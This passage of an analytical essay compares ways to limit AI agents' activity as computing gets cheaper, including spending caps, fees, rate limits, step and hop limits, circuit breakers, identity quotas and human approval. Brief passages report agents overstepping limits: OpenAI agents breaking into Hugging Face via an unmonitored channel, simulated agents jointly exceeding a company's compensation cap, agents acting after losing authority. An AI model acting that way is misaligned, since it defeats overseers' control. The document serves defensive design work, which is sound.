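The last row changes as computing prices fall. A chip shortage can delay that fall but probably not prevent it. The costs of review and liability depend on who the operator is, so the same payment or email can cost one operator 50 cents and another almost nothing. Companies with a reputation and assets to lose will keep paying to be careful. The price of computing matters most for operators with neither, and for harms too small for anyone to pursue, because little else deters the operator in those cases.

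## Do spending caps and fees still work when computing is cheap?

A spending cap allows more steps as the price of each step falls, as the opening section showed for budgets. A fee unrelated to computing, such as one paid to whoever receives a message, doesn't weaken as computing gets cheaper, but it is harder to set and collect.

### How a cap loosens

If a step costs five cents, a monthly cap of $50 allows 1,000 steps. If the price of a step then falls by a factor of g each year, the number of steps the same cap allows after t years is

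N = (B/c)·gᵗ

where B is the cap and c is the cost of a step at the start. To keep the limit at 1,000 steps, the operator has to divide the cap by gᵗ. The table uses the fivefold to tenfold yearly declines that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

| Time | Steps that $50 buys | Cap that still allows 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | $50 |
| After 1 year | 5,000 to 10,000 | $5 to $10 |
| After 2 years | 25,000 to 100,000 | 50 cents to $2 |
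| After 3 years | 125,000 to 1 million | 5 to 40 cents |

This means lowering the cap by 13% to 17% each month. It is less clear which price the cap should follow. Zhu's index for the whole market fell by 40% a year, which would bring the cap down to $30 after one year. With that cap, an operator whose steps had become ten times cheaper could still take 6,000 of them, while one who used the newest model at an unchanged price could take only 600. An operator could instead tie the cap to its own average cost per step. But a cap of 1,000 times that average is the same as a limit of 1,000 steps, and counting the steps would be simpler.

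AWS describes cost controls whose alarm thresholds adjust automatically to a rolling baseline. If that baseline is recent spending, the alarm won't detect an increase in activity that is offset by lower prices. For example, an agent that takes ten times as many steps at a tenth of the price per step spends the same as before.

Google Cloud offers only fixed-amount caps (*Manage spend cap budgets*), so an operator who wants an indexed cap has to change the amount every month or write a program to do it. It also counts usage of some services at list price, so a customer with a 20% discount reaches a $50 cap when the bill is $40.

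Most operators have little reason to hold activity constant. They set a cap at what they can afford to lose, and that amount doesn't shrink when steps get cheaper. If the price elasticity of demand is 1, they want ten times as many steps at a tenth of the price, so a $50 cap is still right.

When the price of computing falls, the cap on a single run should fall too, but by a smaller proportion. In the opening section's $20 task, a rational agent gives up after spending $4.30 if each step costs ten cents. If each step costs one cent, it gives up after 90 failures, having spent 90 cents. So when the price falls tenfold, the operator can lower the cap to about a fifth of its old level, and the agent can still take twice as many steps. People who receive the agent's requests might prefer a tighter limit, but they don't set the cap.

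### What providers' caps do

A cap works only if the provider stops serving requests once an account reaches it. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes between an alert, which notifies the customer while requests continue, and a hard limit, which makes further requests fail. The customer has to switch the hard limit on.

OpenAI's limits haven't always worked this way. In the forum thread *Project limits not being respected*, a user reports that OpenAI's support staff said project limits had stopped blocking requests and only sent notifications. Another thread, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes documentation to the same effect. A customer who had set a limit before that change could have kept relying on it to block requests.

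Anthropic's *Rate limits*, Google's *Billing* and Mistral AI's *Usage limits* also describe caps that stop requests. AWS's *Governing Amazon Bedrock costs* warns that budget alerts don't stop spending, so Bedrock customers have to build their own cutoff.

| Provider | What a monthly cap can cover | At the cap | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | organisation or project | requests fail if the hard limit is on | slight overruns |
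| Anthropic | organisation or workspace | requests fail | a cap on the default workspace may miss agents that Anthropic hosts |
| Google, Gemini models | billing account or project | service pauses | delay of up to about ten minutes; agent sessions may overrun a project's cap |
| Mistral AI | workspace | requests fail | – |
| AWS, Bedrock | team or other group the customer defines | alert only, unless the customer adds a stop | cost data up to 24 hours late |

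None of these caps applies to a single API key, the code a program uses to charge requests to an account, so a thief who copies one key can use up whatever remains of the project's allowance. Companies can set narrower limits for individual employees. An example in Anthropic's documentation gives every developer $500 a month and also limits contractors to $100 a day. The daily limit would stop a run that gets stuck overnight long before it used up the monthly budget.

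AWS recommends setting separate limits for each pass through an agent's loop, each task and each day, and enforcing them with software outside that loop. It also suggests slowing the agent at set thresholds rather than stopping it abruptly.

A ten-minute delay in enforcing a spending cap can matter. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer whose charges rose by $200 in 20 minutes, even after the developer had deleted all the keys. At that rate, a $50 cap enforced ten minutes late would lead to a $150 bill. Cheaper computing reduces the amount overspent, but not the number of steps agents take during the delay. A thousand agents that each take a step every ten seconds take 60,000 steps in ten minutes, whether those steps cost $3,000 or $60 in total.

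The customer can also undo a cap. If someone lifts a Google Cloud cap to finish an urgent job, the cap stays off for the rest of the month unless they set a higher amount. Google's prepaid accounts stop working when the balance reaches zero, but Google recommends automatic top-ups, which remove that limit unless the customer also restricts the monthly total. And a cap on model use doesn't cover everything an agent can buy. After a cap has paused other services, Google Cloud continues to charge for storage and for rented machines, which were the main expense in the DN42 case.

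Providers also impose their own caps, even on operators who don't want one. Anthropic limits customers to $500, $1,000 or $200,000 a month, depending on their tier, though the largest customers negotiate their own terms. These caps also cover Claude Code on pay-as-you-go accounts, which otherwise have no hard stop. The lowest cap allows 10,000 steps a month at five cents each but 200,000 at a quarter of a cent, so it permits more activity as prices fall unless Anthropic lowers it. Customers also move to higher tiers as they use the service more. The cap resets each month, so an agent that has kept retrying since hitting it can then resume work.

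### How high should a fee be?

A fee can make an operator take account of harm to others, which the operator's own calculation leaves out. Suppose an operator's n actions bring in V(n) in total, cost c + k each for computing and everything else, and do H(n) of harm to other people. The best number of actions for everyone together maximises

V(n) − (c + k)·n − H(n)

At that number, one more action would bring in exactly what it costs, including the harm:

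V′(n) = c + k + H′(n)

An operator who ignores the harm but pays a fee f per action stops where V′(n) = c + k + f. This gives the same number of actions if f = H′(n), so the fee should equal the harm that one more action does to others. The rule is named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed such taxes in the early twentieth century.

This formula for the fee doesn't include computing cost. When computing gets cheaper, the fee needs to change only if the additional activity changes how much harm each action does.

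In the opening section's email example, cheaper computing lowered the smallest success chance worth acting on from 0.15% to about 0.026%. A five-cent fee per email, equal to the value of the attention each one wasted, would raise it back to 0.15%. The recipient would also get the money, whereas proof-of-work would spend it on computing. But the fee wouldn't deter the fraudster who expects to make $5 per attempt.

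A fee also limits how many actions a spending cap can allow as computing gets cheaper, provided the agent pays for both from the same budget. With five cents of computing and a five-cent fee per action, a $50 cap allows 500 actions. Even if computing became free, the cap would allow only 1,000. AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* describes a limit on what agents can pay others. The limit operates outside the model, so malicious text the agent reads can't raise it.

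It is difficult to measure the harm on which the fee should depend. One person may welcome a message that another finds useless, and the sender often can't tell which. Harm also depends on how busy the recipient is. In a standard model of a queue, requests arrive at random at an average rate of a per day, and a reviewer can handle s per day on average. One more request then adds a total of

a/(s − a)²

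days of waiting for the others. If the reviewer can handle ten requests a day and receives five, an extra request adds about five hours. If the reviewer already receives nine, it adds nine days. The right fee is then 45 times as high, although the request itself is the same.

Naito proposes combining features such as a submission's length and number of references into a score that estimates the work it causes, but notes that nobody has validated such a score against actual review times. An institution can also adjust a fee or, as Naito suggests, a waiting period until the number of submissions it admits matches its capacity. This controls the queue without measuring harm, but the resulting fee or wait may be higher or lower than the harm warrants.

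### Fees, deposits and taxes on volume

Recipients who set a fee per request can charge even operators nobody can trace, by ignoring requests that come without payment. They can also waive the fee for people they know. However, small payments are expensive to collect. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, points out that payment processors charge a minimum of about 30 cents plus a percentage, which is more than a five-cent fee would bring in. Xu suggests that agents pay each other through blockchain networks, for example a tenth of a cent for one call to a model, but the paper doesn't test this. A simpler solution is for a website to sell $10 of credit and deduct five cents per request.

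A refundable deposit puts more of the cost on unwanted messages. The sender deposits an amount D, which the recipient keeps only if the message was unwanted. If a share u of a sender's messages is unwanted, each message costs the sender u·D on average. With a five-cent deposit, a sender whose recipients reject 2% of messages pays a tenth of a cent per message, while a spammer whose recipients reject 99% pays almost five cents. But recipients could make money by rejecting messages they wanted, and judging each message takes time.

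Naito objects that deposits disadvantage people with little money, and that if one deposit covers several submissions, the additional ones are free. Xu would let an agent pledge its reputation as collateral for its transactions. This gives an established agent something to lose but hardly affects a new one, because in Xu's system anyone can create another identity at will.

A volume tax charges only for use above an allowance. If a platform allowed 1,000 free messages a month and charged five cents for each additional one, an operator sending a million would owe almost $50,000. The operator could avoid the tax by splitting the messages evenly across 1,000 accounts, so the platform would have to check who owns them.

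### Evidence from patents and web crawlers

The European Patent Office has long charged for volume in this way. Examiners have to check each claim in a patent application, a numbered statement of what the patent is to protect. According to Mondaq's *EPO Gets Tough on Complex Applications*, the office used to charge €45 for each claim after the tenth, but from April 2008 it charged €200 for each claim after the fifteenth. The European Patent Office (2009) said the new fees were meant to shift more of the cost of examination to applicants and encourage shorter applications with fewer claims.

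The law firm Hoffmann Eitle (2008) calculated that the fees for a typical patent application with 20 claims would rise from €450 to €1,000. Fees fell for applications with 11 to 16 claims and rose only for those with more.

*Patent Quality and Examination in Europe* (2016) reports that the number of claims in granted patents began to fall in 2008, when the fees took effect. The timing suggests that applicants responded to the fees, although the office made other reforms in the same period. Independent claims, which define an invention without referring to other claims, became longer. Naito cites a 2025 working paper by Lefebre and colleagues, who found that patents still covered as much as before.

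Applicants could also reorganise their applications to pay less. Hoffmann Eitle and Banner Witcoff's *New Fee Structure for the European Patent Office Begins April 1* (2009) both suggested combining several claims into one that lists alternatives. Mondaq noted that splitting an application with 24 or more claims could save money. Dividing 24 claims equally between two applications avoided €1,800 in claims fees, though the applicant had to pay the other fees twice. *Patent Quality and Examination in Europe* also found that the office failed to curb divisional applications, which applicants split off from earlier ones.

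The fee therefore reduced the number of claims but probably reduced examiners' work by less. Agents could adapt in similar ways at little cost, for example by putting ten questions into one request if a website charged per request. Naito's score counts several features, so that shortening one part of a submission tends to lengthen another. But Naito expects language models to get better at rewriting submissions to lower the score, perhaps within a year or two.

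Some websites have also begun to charge AI crawlers. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, launched a private trial that lets site owners set a price per request. A crawler that hasn't agreed to pay receives a "payment required" response instead of the page. The launch isn't evidence that crawlers are willing to pay. A crawler can avoid the fee by posing as an ordinary visitor, so sites still need a way to recognise crawlers and block those that don't pay.

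### Can a fee limit a wealthy sender?

Naito argues that a fee taxes high-volume senders without limiting how much they send. Anyone who expects to earn more than the fee from each submission will pay it every time. Since some people are thousands of times richer than others, a fee high enough to restrain the richest would exclude many other people. Subscriptions and volume discounts weaken a fee further because they make additional submissions cheap or free.

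To show that an alternative is possible, Naito describes a scheme that takes people's time instead of money. Before each additional submission, anyone who exceeds the ordinary limits would have to wait, perhaps two hours, at an office that checks identities. Naito doesn't recommend the scheme as it stands, partly because it would be especially hard on people with disabilities and those who live far from an office.

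A company could hire people to do the waiting. At $30 an hour, a two-hour wait costs $60, so 100,000 submissions would cost $6 million, the same as with a $60 fee. But the company would need about 100 people waiting full-time for a year, and recruiting them takes longer than transferring money. If a submission were worth $10,000, the company could pay someone to wait for up to 333 hours without losing money. Naito accepts that waiting doesn't deter such valuable submissions, and relies on a cap on reviewers' working time to prevent overload.

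Under the rule above, a sender who pays for all the harm and still profits should be free to continue. This is reasonable if the money can repair the harm. A website can use crawlers' fees to rent more servers within minutes. A patent office can hire more examiners, but it has to train them first. A person who receives thousands of messages can't buy more time, though the payments may be adequate compensation. Naito's objection is therefore strongest where capacity grows slowly. A free allowance or fee waivers can reduce the burden on poorer senders without changing what the largest ones pay.

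Supporters of fees can reply that a limit without a price blocks valuable use. Suppose one sender has 30 messages worth $1 each after costs, another has ten worth one cent each, and every message does five cents of harm. If each sender may send ten, the total gain after subtracting the harm is $9.10, because the limit blocks 20 useful messages and allows ten that do more harm than good. With a five-cent fee and no limit, the first sender sends all 30 and the second sends none, for a gain of $28.50.

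The fee works better here because the example assumes that the harm is known and the same for every message. In 1974, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that a quantity limit can be safer when the harm of each additional action rises steeply and nobody knows how much senders are willing to pay. A website with spare capacity loses little if its fee is slightly too low. But the reviewer who can handle ten requests a day already receives nine, so the same mistake could make the queue grow indefinitely.

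## Which limits work whatever computing costs?

A quantity limit caps the number of requests, steps or messages instead of spending, so it doesn't loosen as computing gets cheaper. If a reviewer can handle only ten requests a day, for example, a quantity limit can hold requests to ten however much senders would pay to send more. Operators can get around such limits by opening more accounts, restarting a run or raising a cap they set themselves. A limit tight enough to stop a stuck agent may also stop a useful one.

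### Rate limits

A rate limit sets how many requests an account may send in a given period. Model providers use rate limits to share out their computing capacity, and websites use them to protect their servers. Anthropic enforces its limits with a common method called the token bucket. The "tokens" in the name are permits to send a request, not units of text.

Each account has a bucket that holds at most b permits and gains r permits a second. When a request arrives, the server does the following:

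1. It adds the permits that have built up since the last request, but never fills the bucket beyond b.
2. If the bucket contains at least one permit, the server removes one and accepts the request.
3. If the bucket is empty, the server refuses the request or makes it wait.

In t seconds, an account that starts with a full bucket can therefore send at most

b + r·t

requests. Suppose the bucket holds ten permits and gains one a second. If an idle agent suddenly sends 15 requests, the server accepts ten and refuses five. Three seconds later the bucket has three new permits, so three of the five can get through on a second try. The agent can send at most 70 requests in the first minute and 86,410 in the first day. The size of the bucket thus matters for short bursts but hardly at all over a day.

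A rate limit caps how fast an agent can act, but not how long it can keep going. An agent limited to one password guess a second can still make 2.6 million guesses in a month. Those guesses cost about $260,000 if each uses ten cents of computing, and about $2,600 if each uses a tenth of a cent. Cheaper computing doesn't change the limit, but it lets more operators keep an agent running at the limit for months. A rate limit also slows a chain reaction between agents but doesn't end it.

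Providers also limit how many tokens an account may use per minute, and how much an agent can do within such a limit depends on which tokens count toward it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic stopped counting input read from the cache. An agent that took 96.3% of its input from the cache, as in Smékal's coding runs, could then read up to 27 times as much text before reaching the same input limit. A separate limit on output still applied.

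Anthropic sets its limits for a whole organisation, so an operator can't get around them by creating more API keys within it. A website that doesn't require an account can often identify visitors only by their network address. An operator with a thousand addresses then gets a thousand separate allowances, while everyone at a university with a single shared address may have to split one.

### When agents compete for the same limit

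A shared rate limit blocks more useful work when many agents use it without coordinating. *HiveMind* (2026) tested this with a mock server and simple programs that imitated coding agents by making a series of model calls. All of the programs finished when five ran at once, but 72% to 100% failed when ten or more did, because they sent requests at the same time and gave up when the server refused them. A scheduler that queued the requests lowered the failure rate to between 0% and 18% under the same limit, though the work took longer.

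Retrying refused requests can prolong the delay. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes what happened when one provider failed and 100 simultaneous tasks switched to another that allowed 15 requests a minute. Each refused task retried after exactly two seconds, so the tasks together could send up to 3,000 requests a minute, and the constant retries kept the second provider's limit exhausted. Making each task wait for a random time spread out the retries and let the limit recover. Even then, 100 requests take almost seven minutes at 15 a minute.

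Researchers can also mistake a rate limit for restraint by agents. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026) studied when agents choose to intervene in online forums. At first, its experiments ran more than four copies of Claude in parallel. About 82% of the calls in one part of the study returned errors, and the analysis software recorded them as agents deciding not to respond. The error rate fell below 2% when only one or two copies ran at a time. Researchers need to rule out this kind of error before treating agents' silence as evidence that they limit themselves.

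### Caps on steps and sub-agents

A cap on steps ends a run after a fixed number of passes through the agent's loop. The developer or operator usually sets it, and it directly limits the agent's persistence. In the 2025 versions of three agent frameworks, the default caps were 10 turns for the OpenAI Agents SDK, 20 iterations for CrewAI and 25 steps for LangGraph. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because LangGraph typically counted a model call and the tool call that followed it as two steps. Its default therefore allowed about 12 rounds.

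Such low defaults can block a lot of useful work. In the opening section's example, each step had a 5% chance of solving a solvable task. A cap of 10 steps would make the agent abandon 60% of the tasks it could have solved, compared with 0.6% for a cap of 100. But on an impossible task, the higher cap would let the agent take ten times as many steps. Developers who build agents for long tasks therefore raise the default, and cheaper computing gives them less reason to keep it low.

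Another weakness of a cap on time is that it allows more steps as models get faster. An agent that takes a step every ten seconds can take 360 steps in an hour. If a faster model takes one step a second, the agent can take 3,600 in the same time.

The cap also has to cover the right loop. Hou and colleagues point out that a turn limit on one agent doesn't stop a larger loop that keeps calling it. If an agent is limited to ten turns and a second agent checks its work and sends it back, each rejection can start another ten turns. Of the 68 unbounded loops they confirmed, 17 retried failed operations and 14 were conversations among several agents. In one project, the program kept asking a model for a plan, with no limit on attempts, until it received one that it could read and accept.

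Sub-agents multiply the number of steps a run can take. Suppose each agent may take ten steps and start five sub-agents, down to three levels below the first agent. The run can then involve 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents and 1,560 steps without any agent exceeding its own cap. A single cap on the total steps taken by all agents in the run avoids this problem.

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested a total of this kind, measured in text tokens, on customer-service tasks. Control software outside the agent's reach gives each part of a task one budget. Retrying, changing the plan or switching to another agent doesn't renew it. If a part uses up its budget, the software can allow a limited number of further tries, which draw on a small reserve for the whole run.

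On ordinary tasks, the budgets did not reduce the success rate, which stayed at 76% with one model and rose from 83% to 86% with another. Chen and colleagues then had tools return huge amounts of useless text to waste the agent's tokens. In the most extreme case, the budgets cut the first model's use from 913,000 tokens a task to about 211,000. When the tools returned false errors instead, the budgets cut token use by only 5%. However, the experiment included at most four false errors per task, which raised token use by only about a fifth without the budgets, so there was little waste to prevent.

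Under attack, the agent completed 55% to 64% of its tasks with the reserve, but only 21% to 31% without it, depending on the kind of attack. A hard stop at the first sign of trouble would therefore have blocked much of the work that the agent could still finish. *POIROT* (2026) describes a gentler stop for agents that consult one another. After eight model calls, the software prompts an agent to give its final answer immediately, so the earlier calls aren't wasted.

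*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, which capped each agent's actions in a simulated social network. The agents followed a fictional mayoral election and posted, replied to or liked messages. Each agent saw ten posts a round. With a cap of 12 actions a round, the agents came close to the cap whichever method the network used to select posts. With a cap of 20, they averaged between 15.6 and 16.9 actions, depending on the method.

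The tighter cap had therefore held down activity and hidden the effect of the selection method. Asking the agents to behave realistically and reason before acting reduced activity even more, to an average of about two actions a round. An operator who wants more activity can leave such instructions out, but a cap that the platform enforces still applies. The agents ran mainly on a small model with four billion parameters, and Sarangi and colleagues warn against treating the results as firm findings about real social media.

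### Hop counts and loop detection

Each internet packet carries a number, called the time to live, that prevents it from circulating forever. The sender sets it, often to 64. Every router that forwards the packet subtracts one, and the router that reduces the number to zero discards the packet and normally notifies the sender. If two faulty routers keep passing a packet back and forth, one that started at 64 disappears after at most 64 hops, without any router having to recognise the loop or understand what the packet contains.

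Agents could attach a similar number to their messages. An agent that replies to a message or passes on part of a task would subtract one, and at zero no agent could act on the message. The developers of a communication protocol would have to define the number, and the software on each side would have to enforce it. This limits chain reactions and has little effect on a single agent that keeps retrying. If each action triggers m others on average, a limit of h hops holds the mean total, including the first action, to

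1 + m + m² + … + mʰ

In the opening section, a chain with m at 1.125 could continue until the money ran out. With a limit of ten hops, it would average about 21 actions. With m at 2, the same limit allows an average of 2,047. A hop limit guarantees that every chain ends, but when each action triggers several others, keeping the total small also requires a limit on the number of responses.

The comparison with packets fails when an agent writes a new message instead of forwarding the old one, because a new email or web request starts with a full count. Delegation is easier to control, because a sub-agent often needs permission to use its operator's accounts, and that permission can include the count. In *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity system for agents, the first grant of authority sets how many times agents may pass it on, three by default. Every later grant must be at least as narrow as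 the one before it, so no agent can increase the budget or extend the expiry date. Short-lived sub-agents get permissions that typically expire within minutes. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a similar system that checks the whole chain of permissions every time and rejects requests that exceed the maximum depth.

A depth limit can also block legitimate work that needs one more level of delegation. *LCM* (2026), a system for managing long agent histories, therefore uses a different rule to prevent a chain of agents from each handing off the entire task without doing any work. Before delegating, a sub-agent must state which part of the task it is handing over and which part it will do itself. This allows a long chain if each agent keeps some of the work, but it relies on those statements being accurate. The rule doesn't apply when an agent splits its task among several sub-agents working in parallel.

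Email systems have long used simple rules to break loops. Mail servers add a line to each message they forward, and a server can reject a message with too many of these lines. Under a 2004 standard, automatic reply programs should label their replies and not answer messages that carry such a label. Agents could adopt the same practice, but labeling every agent's messages as automatic would also stop useful exchanges between agents. Looking for repeated text is less reliable, since a language model can generate the same message in different words each time.

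### Automatic halts

An automatic halt stops or slows activity when a measurement passes a threshold. The operator of a platform or market usually sets it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this a circuit breaker and uses the term for both limits on single agents and pauses of a whole market. For markets in which agents trade with one another, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes triggers such as a sudden rise in transactions or one group taking over a scarce resource. The response would start with higher fees or rate limits for the agents involved and could end with a pause of all non-essential activity. Neither paper reports a test with agents.

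Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers since the late 1980s, with mixed results. In May 2010, as American share prices collapsed within minutes, a circuit breaker automatically paused trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds. The pause gave buyers time to return, and prices soon began to recover. American exchanges now stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, and they did so four times in March 2020.

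China introduced a similar system in January 2016, with a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and a halt for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Trading stopped for the day on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and regulators then suspended the system. A common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before a halt could trap them, which helped trigger the halt. The thresholds were also so close together that the market reached the second soon after the first.

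A halt suits sudden chain reactions, like the price collapse of 2010, but does little against slow growth. Suppose a website has an alarm that goes off when traffic doubles from one week to the next. If cheaper computing raises traffic by 10% a week, the alarm never goes off, though traffic grows about 140-fold in a year. A fixed threshold would catch the increase, but the website would need to raise the threshold whenever legitimate use grows.

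A threshold for halting agents is easiest to set when the normal level of an activity is zero. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to work in isolation, so an alarm for any message between them would have gone off at the first one, provided OpenAI's monitoring covered the channel they used.

A halt blocks nothing until it is triggered. Once triggered, it also stops people and agents that had no part in the problem, which an attacker can exploit by causing false alarms. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that activity resume fully only after somebody has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. Frequent false alarms could therefore keep a system closed for long periods.

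### Quotas for verified people and organisations

A quota on each account doesn't stop an operator who can buy more accounts. If an account costs a dollars and allows L actions before it expires or the platform closes it, opening new ones adds

a/L

dollars to the cost of each action. Suppose an account costs $1 and allows 1,000 emails. The operator in the opening section, whose emails earn four cents each, would pay only a tenth of a cent more per email. The quota then works like a very small fee.

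A platform can raise this cost by tying the quota to a verified person or company. If borrowing somebody's identity for the same 1,000 emails costs $200, each email costs 20 cents more, and the operator loses money. The quota limits volume however cheap computing is, but only if the platform can detect most borrowed identities. An operator could also get extra quotas by registering several companies.

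The NIH caps grant applications per person, but this kind of limit doesn't cap the total if more people start to submit. If cheap agents led a million newcomers to send two submissions each, reviewers would receive two million more without anyone exceeding the quota.

Verifying people's identity puts their privacy at risk. From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two popular Korean sites, and the country's Constitutional Court struck down the requirement a year later. In a less intrusive method, one institution checks a person's identity and issues a digital credential that reveals only that the holder is a real person. If the credential produces a different pseudonym for each website, a site can count the holder's requests but can't link them to activity elsewhere.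 The institution still has to verify people, and hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of identity.

A quota also has to cover everything that an operator's agents do together. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a company in which agents with five different roles dealt with the same customer in turn. Each agent could pay compensation up to its own limit, but the company's policy allowed no more than $40 per customer per quarter. Although the agents could look up earlier payments, they exceeded the shared cap in 47 of 60 runs, and no agent had to break its own limit for this to happen. Even the best-performing of the ten models exceeded the cap in two of its six runs.

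Ma and colleagues then used other agents to find the cause and rewrite the company's controls. The total stayed within the cap in all 20 new runs with a single model. The cap was in dollars, but a shared limit on messages or requests could fail the same way if each agent checked only its own count.

Agents can also set a shared limit themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents managed a fishery and voted on rules, including catch limits that the software then enforced. The chance that all five survived was 22.5 percentage points higher with self-government when fish were plentiful, but this advantage disappeared when the fishery couldn't feed them all. The result doesn't show that agents would agree to protect outsiders, because these agents were protecting their own future income.

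### Human approval

The number of people available to check an agent's actions can also limit how many actions it takes. An operator can program the agent to wait for approval, or a recipient or a law can require it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems. If the software actually waits, approval limits volume, persistence and chain reactions. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action can check at most 960 in an eight-hour day, however cheap computing becomes.

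When more items arrive than reviewers can handle, either a queue forms or reviewers spend less time on each item. Naito cites a study of American patent examiners whose promotions left them less time per application. These examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

The decline in review quality can be hard to notice. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are mistakes, and a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action catches 90% of the mistakes. Of 960 actions a day, nine or ten are mistakes, and about one gets through. If the agent takes 9,600 actions a day and the reviewer spends three seconds on each, the reviewer might catch only 30% of the mistakes. That is 29 a day instead of nine, which looks like an improvement, but 67 get through.

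Requiring human approval only for actions that change something saves less time than it used to, because these actions make up a growing share of what agents do. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 publicly available tools and used download figures to estimate which ones agents use. Tools that act on the outside world, such as by editing files or sending emails, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. If agents made the same number of tool calls in both months, approving every such action would take about 2.4 times as many approvals in February 2026. Most of these tools serve medium-stakes work such as editing files, so an operator could require approval only for payments and other actions that are hard to undo.

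Operators can also switch approval off, for example with a setting Stein mentions in Claude Code that lets the agent skip its permission checks. Approving a plan once at the start is another way to save time, but the situation may change before the agent acts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes agents that commit their organisation to a deal after losing the authority to do so, because the software checked their authority only at the start.

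A recipient that requires human approval can't rely on the sender's word that a person has checked the message. It can have its own staff approve requests, but then it bears the cost. Stein warns that agents able to click and make phone calls could flood government websites or emergency lines, though such risks are still mostly theoretical. An emergency service can't protect itself with a slow approval queue, because real callers would have to wait in it too.

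### How the limits compare

No published experiment seems to have compared these limits in a large population of agents doing real work. The tests with groups of agents used imitation agents or a simulated social network, company or fishery, and none tested hop counts or automatic halts. The ratings in the table are therefore based mostly on how each limit works.

| Limit | Does a fall in computing prices weaken it? | Do many accounts defeat it? | How much useful work does it block? |
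|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | no, but agents can afford to run at the limit for longer | yes, unless the accounts share one limit | little if agents queue their requests, much if they all send at once |
| Cap on steps or sub-agents | no, but operators have less reason to keep it low | yes, and so does restarting the run | much on long tasks if the cap is low |
| Hop count | no | yes, if an agent can start a new message with a full count | little, except for work that needs long chains |
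| Automatic halt | only if the threshold rises with recent activity | only if it measures each account separately | none until it is triggered, then possibly everything |
| Quota for a verified person or organisation | no | no, unless operators can borrow identities cheaply | some, mainly for heavy users and people without documents |
| Human approval | no, but reviewers come under pressure to hurry | no, if all accounts share the same reviewers | everything beyond the reviewers' capacity |
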